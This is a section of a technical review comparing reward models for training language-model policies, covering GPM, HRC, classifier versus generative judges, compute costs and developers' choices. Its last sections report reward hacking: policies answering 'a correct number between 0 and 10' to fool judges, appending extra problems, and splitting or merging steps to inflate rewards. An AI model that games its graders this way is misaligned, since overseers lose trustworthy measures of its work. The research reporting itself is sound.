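Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds, using either GPM or a Bradley-Terry model as the preference model. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt and the preference model compared them. They trained the policy both with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which makes answers with a high average win rate more likely, and with their own method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses the average log-odds instead.

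They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. The results after three rounds were:

| Reward model size and method | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM | Controlled, Bradley-Terry | Controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
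|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

In all four comparisons, the policy trained with GPM had a higher raw win rate than its Bradley-Terry counterpart but a lower length-controlled one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may give higher scores to answers that meet several needs at once, which tend to be longer. But GPM may also have learned to reward length itself. The GPM policy with the longest answers scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation graded by GPT-4, compared with 8.26 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart and 8.03 for the starting model. So at least in this run, training with GPM made the policy worse at conversation.

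Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training loss for length. After one round with the 2B models, the controlled win rates were almost identical, at 45.6% for GPM and 45.5% for Bradley-Terry, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Both training methods reduce GPM's pairwise preferences to one number per answer in each round by averaging over the policy's other answers. With a Bradley-Terry model, GPO's average is the answer's score minus a constant. With GPM, a cycle in its preferences can affect training because the averages change as the policy's answers change, but there is little time for this to happen in three rounds.

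### Policies trained with HRC

Huang and colleagues used the two parts of HRC, a ranking score and a cyclic part, to change the preferences during training. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), modifies SPPO by using the log-odds

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · ranking part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part

in round t. The idea is to teach general quality before the finer cyclic preferences. With λ = 1, the value in their main experiments, the ranking part has a weight of 2 in round one, 1.71 in round two and 1.58 in round three. The cyclic part's weights are 0, 0.29 and 0.42.

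After three rounds of training with preference models based on Gemma 2B, HRC with DSPPO scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. GPM with SPPO scored 42.1%, and Bradley-Terry with SPPO scored 40.9%. Huang and colleagues report a lead of 3.2 points over the best baseline, which would put HRC with SPPO at about 43.6%. If so, DSPPO, the new training method, accounts for more than half of the 5.9-point lead over Bradley-Terry.

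On AlpacaEval 2.0, HRC with DSPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than HRC with SPPO. When the same preference models were used to train a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, HRC with DSPPO reached 52.2% and Bradley-Terry with SPPO reached 48.8%, so HRC's lead, unlike GPM's, remains after the correction for length. But with preference models based on Llama 3.1 8B, HRC scored lower on MT-Bench after two rounds with DSPPO (8.14) than with SPPO (8.42).

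These gains are weak evidence that cycles matter. DSPPO ignores the cyclic part in the first round and gives the ranking part nearly four times as much weight in the third. The ranking scores are also larger than in ordinary training, which may itself help. Applying the same increases to a Bradley-Terry model's scores would test this.

GPT models judged the responses on all three benchmarks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias and report checks against human judgements. The benchmarks also don't repeat a question for different readers, so they can't show whether a policy gives P to a parent and T to a medical student.

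### Classifier and generative rewards from the same data

*RRC* compares policies trained with a classifier to those trained with a generative judge. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were trained on the same HelpSteer3 pairs, but only the judge was also trained on the annotators' written explanations.

The paper tests several ways of turning the judge's verdicts into rewards. One is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. After written reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it says little about how much better an answer is. The other methods count an answer's wins, either against the policy's other answers or against "anchors", a small set of answers from a fixed model. The table shows results for policies that reason before answering:

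| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Classifier score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

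With probabilities as rewards, the judge was better than the classifier on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. Counting wins instead gave the judge a clear lead on all four. But the paper doesn't include a classifier whose scores are converted into wins the same way, so some of the improvement may come from counting wins rather than from the judge.

The improvement also doesn't come from preserving cycles. A count of wins gives each answer a single number, which can't represent a cycle. When answers compete with one another and the judge votes several times on each pair, *RRC* treats any cycle as an error and discards the preferences with the least support until a consistent ranking remains.

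### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also used its reasoning and direct judges to train policies to write stories. The judges were trained to imitate a 32B "gold" judge, which was trained on Reddit votes on stories. The gold judge then rated the policies' stories.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had also dropped an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

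Further training could also make a reasoning judge less useful. A version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

The gold judge also answers directly, so it may share biases with the direct judges. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. A policy could also get high ratings while producing less varied stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

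*R-Align* (2026) describes a more extreme case with two generative judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three reward-model benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. Benchmark accuracy may not predict this failure because a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and can find those that the judge overrates.

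### Costs during training

The number of comparisons matters more in policy training than in a single evaluation, because the policy produces new answers at every step. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each step of reinforcement learning used 128 prompts with 16 answers each, or 2,048 answers. The table shows how many runs different reward models would need for one such prompt:

| Reward model | Runs for 16 answers |
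|---|---|
| Classifier, multi-head model, GPM or HRC | 16 |
| Pairwise judge, one reference answer | 16 |
| Pairwise judge, every pair once | 120 |
| Pairwise judge, eight anchors | 128 |
| Pairwise judge, every pair with eight votes | 960 |

Judging every pair in both orders takes about K² runs for K answers. *RRC* presents anchors as a way to reduce the number of runs, but they do so only when the number of anchors is less than about half the number of answers. Sorting the answers would take roughly 64 comparisons, but sorting depends on the judge's preferences being consistent.

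A reasoning judge is also slower per run than a classifier of the same size, because it generates many tokens before its verdict. Even with one reference answer per prompt, it can therefore use many times more compute than the classifier.

### What developers use

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe both kinds of reward model, often in combination. The reasons they give concern accuracy, cost and resistance to exploitation, not cyclic preferences.

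*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing Bradley-Terry classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, as a reward model. The stage that uses it comes last in training because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and a late start gives the policy less time to exploit it. The recipe also subtracts a length penalty.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia trained a 235B reasoning judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reads two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Nvidia cites earlier research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, and expects this to reduce exploitation of the reward model.

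*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes a reasoning judge that can also return a tie. When a reference answer is available, the policy receives a reward of 1 for matching or beating it and 0 otherwise. This needs only one comparison per answer, but improving an answer that already matches the reference does not raise the reward. The judge was 83.8% accurate on the developers' benchmark, compared with 64.3% for the 8B scalar model used for an earlier version.

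*GLM-4.5* (2025) combines feedback from fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, scalar reward models and generative ones. It describes the scalar models as efficient, with less noisy scores, but easier for policies to exploit by learning superficial patterns.

### Which rewards do policies exploit more?

There is little direct evidence for the view in *GLM-5* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* that policies exploit classifiers more than generative judges. *RRC* trained policies with both, but the final benchmark scores it reports don't show how much each reward came to overstate the quality of the answers.

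Policies do exploit generative judges. In pilot experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a policy learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" after more than 500 training iterations. The answer fooled some language-model judges because it contained no specific number they could mark wrong.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that added another problem to its answer to a mathematics question. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while the policy's test accuracy fell almost to zero. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, another policy split simple operations into many steps. Under a different reward formula, a policy put its whole solution into one step.

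A classifier can also become harder to exploit without becoming generative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry head and rating heads on a shared backbone, and report that learning from ratings made the Bradley-Terry score harder to exploit on data unlike its training set.
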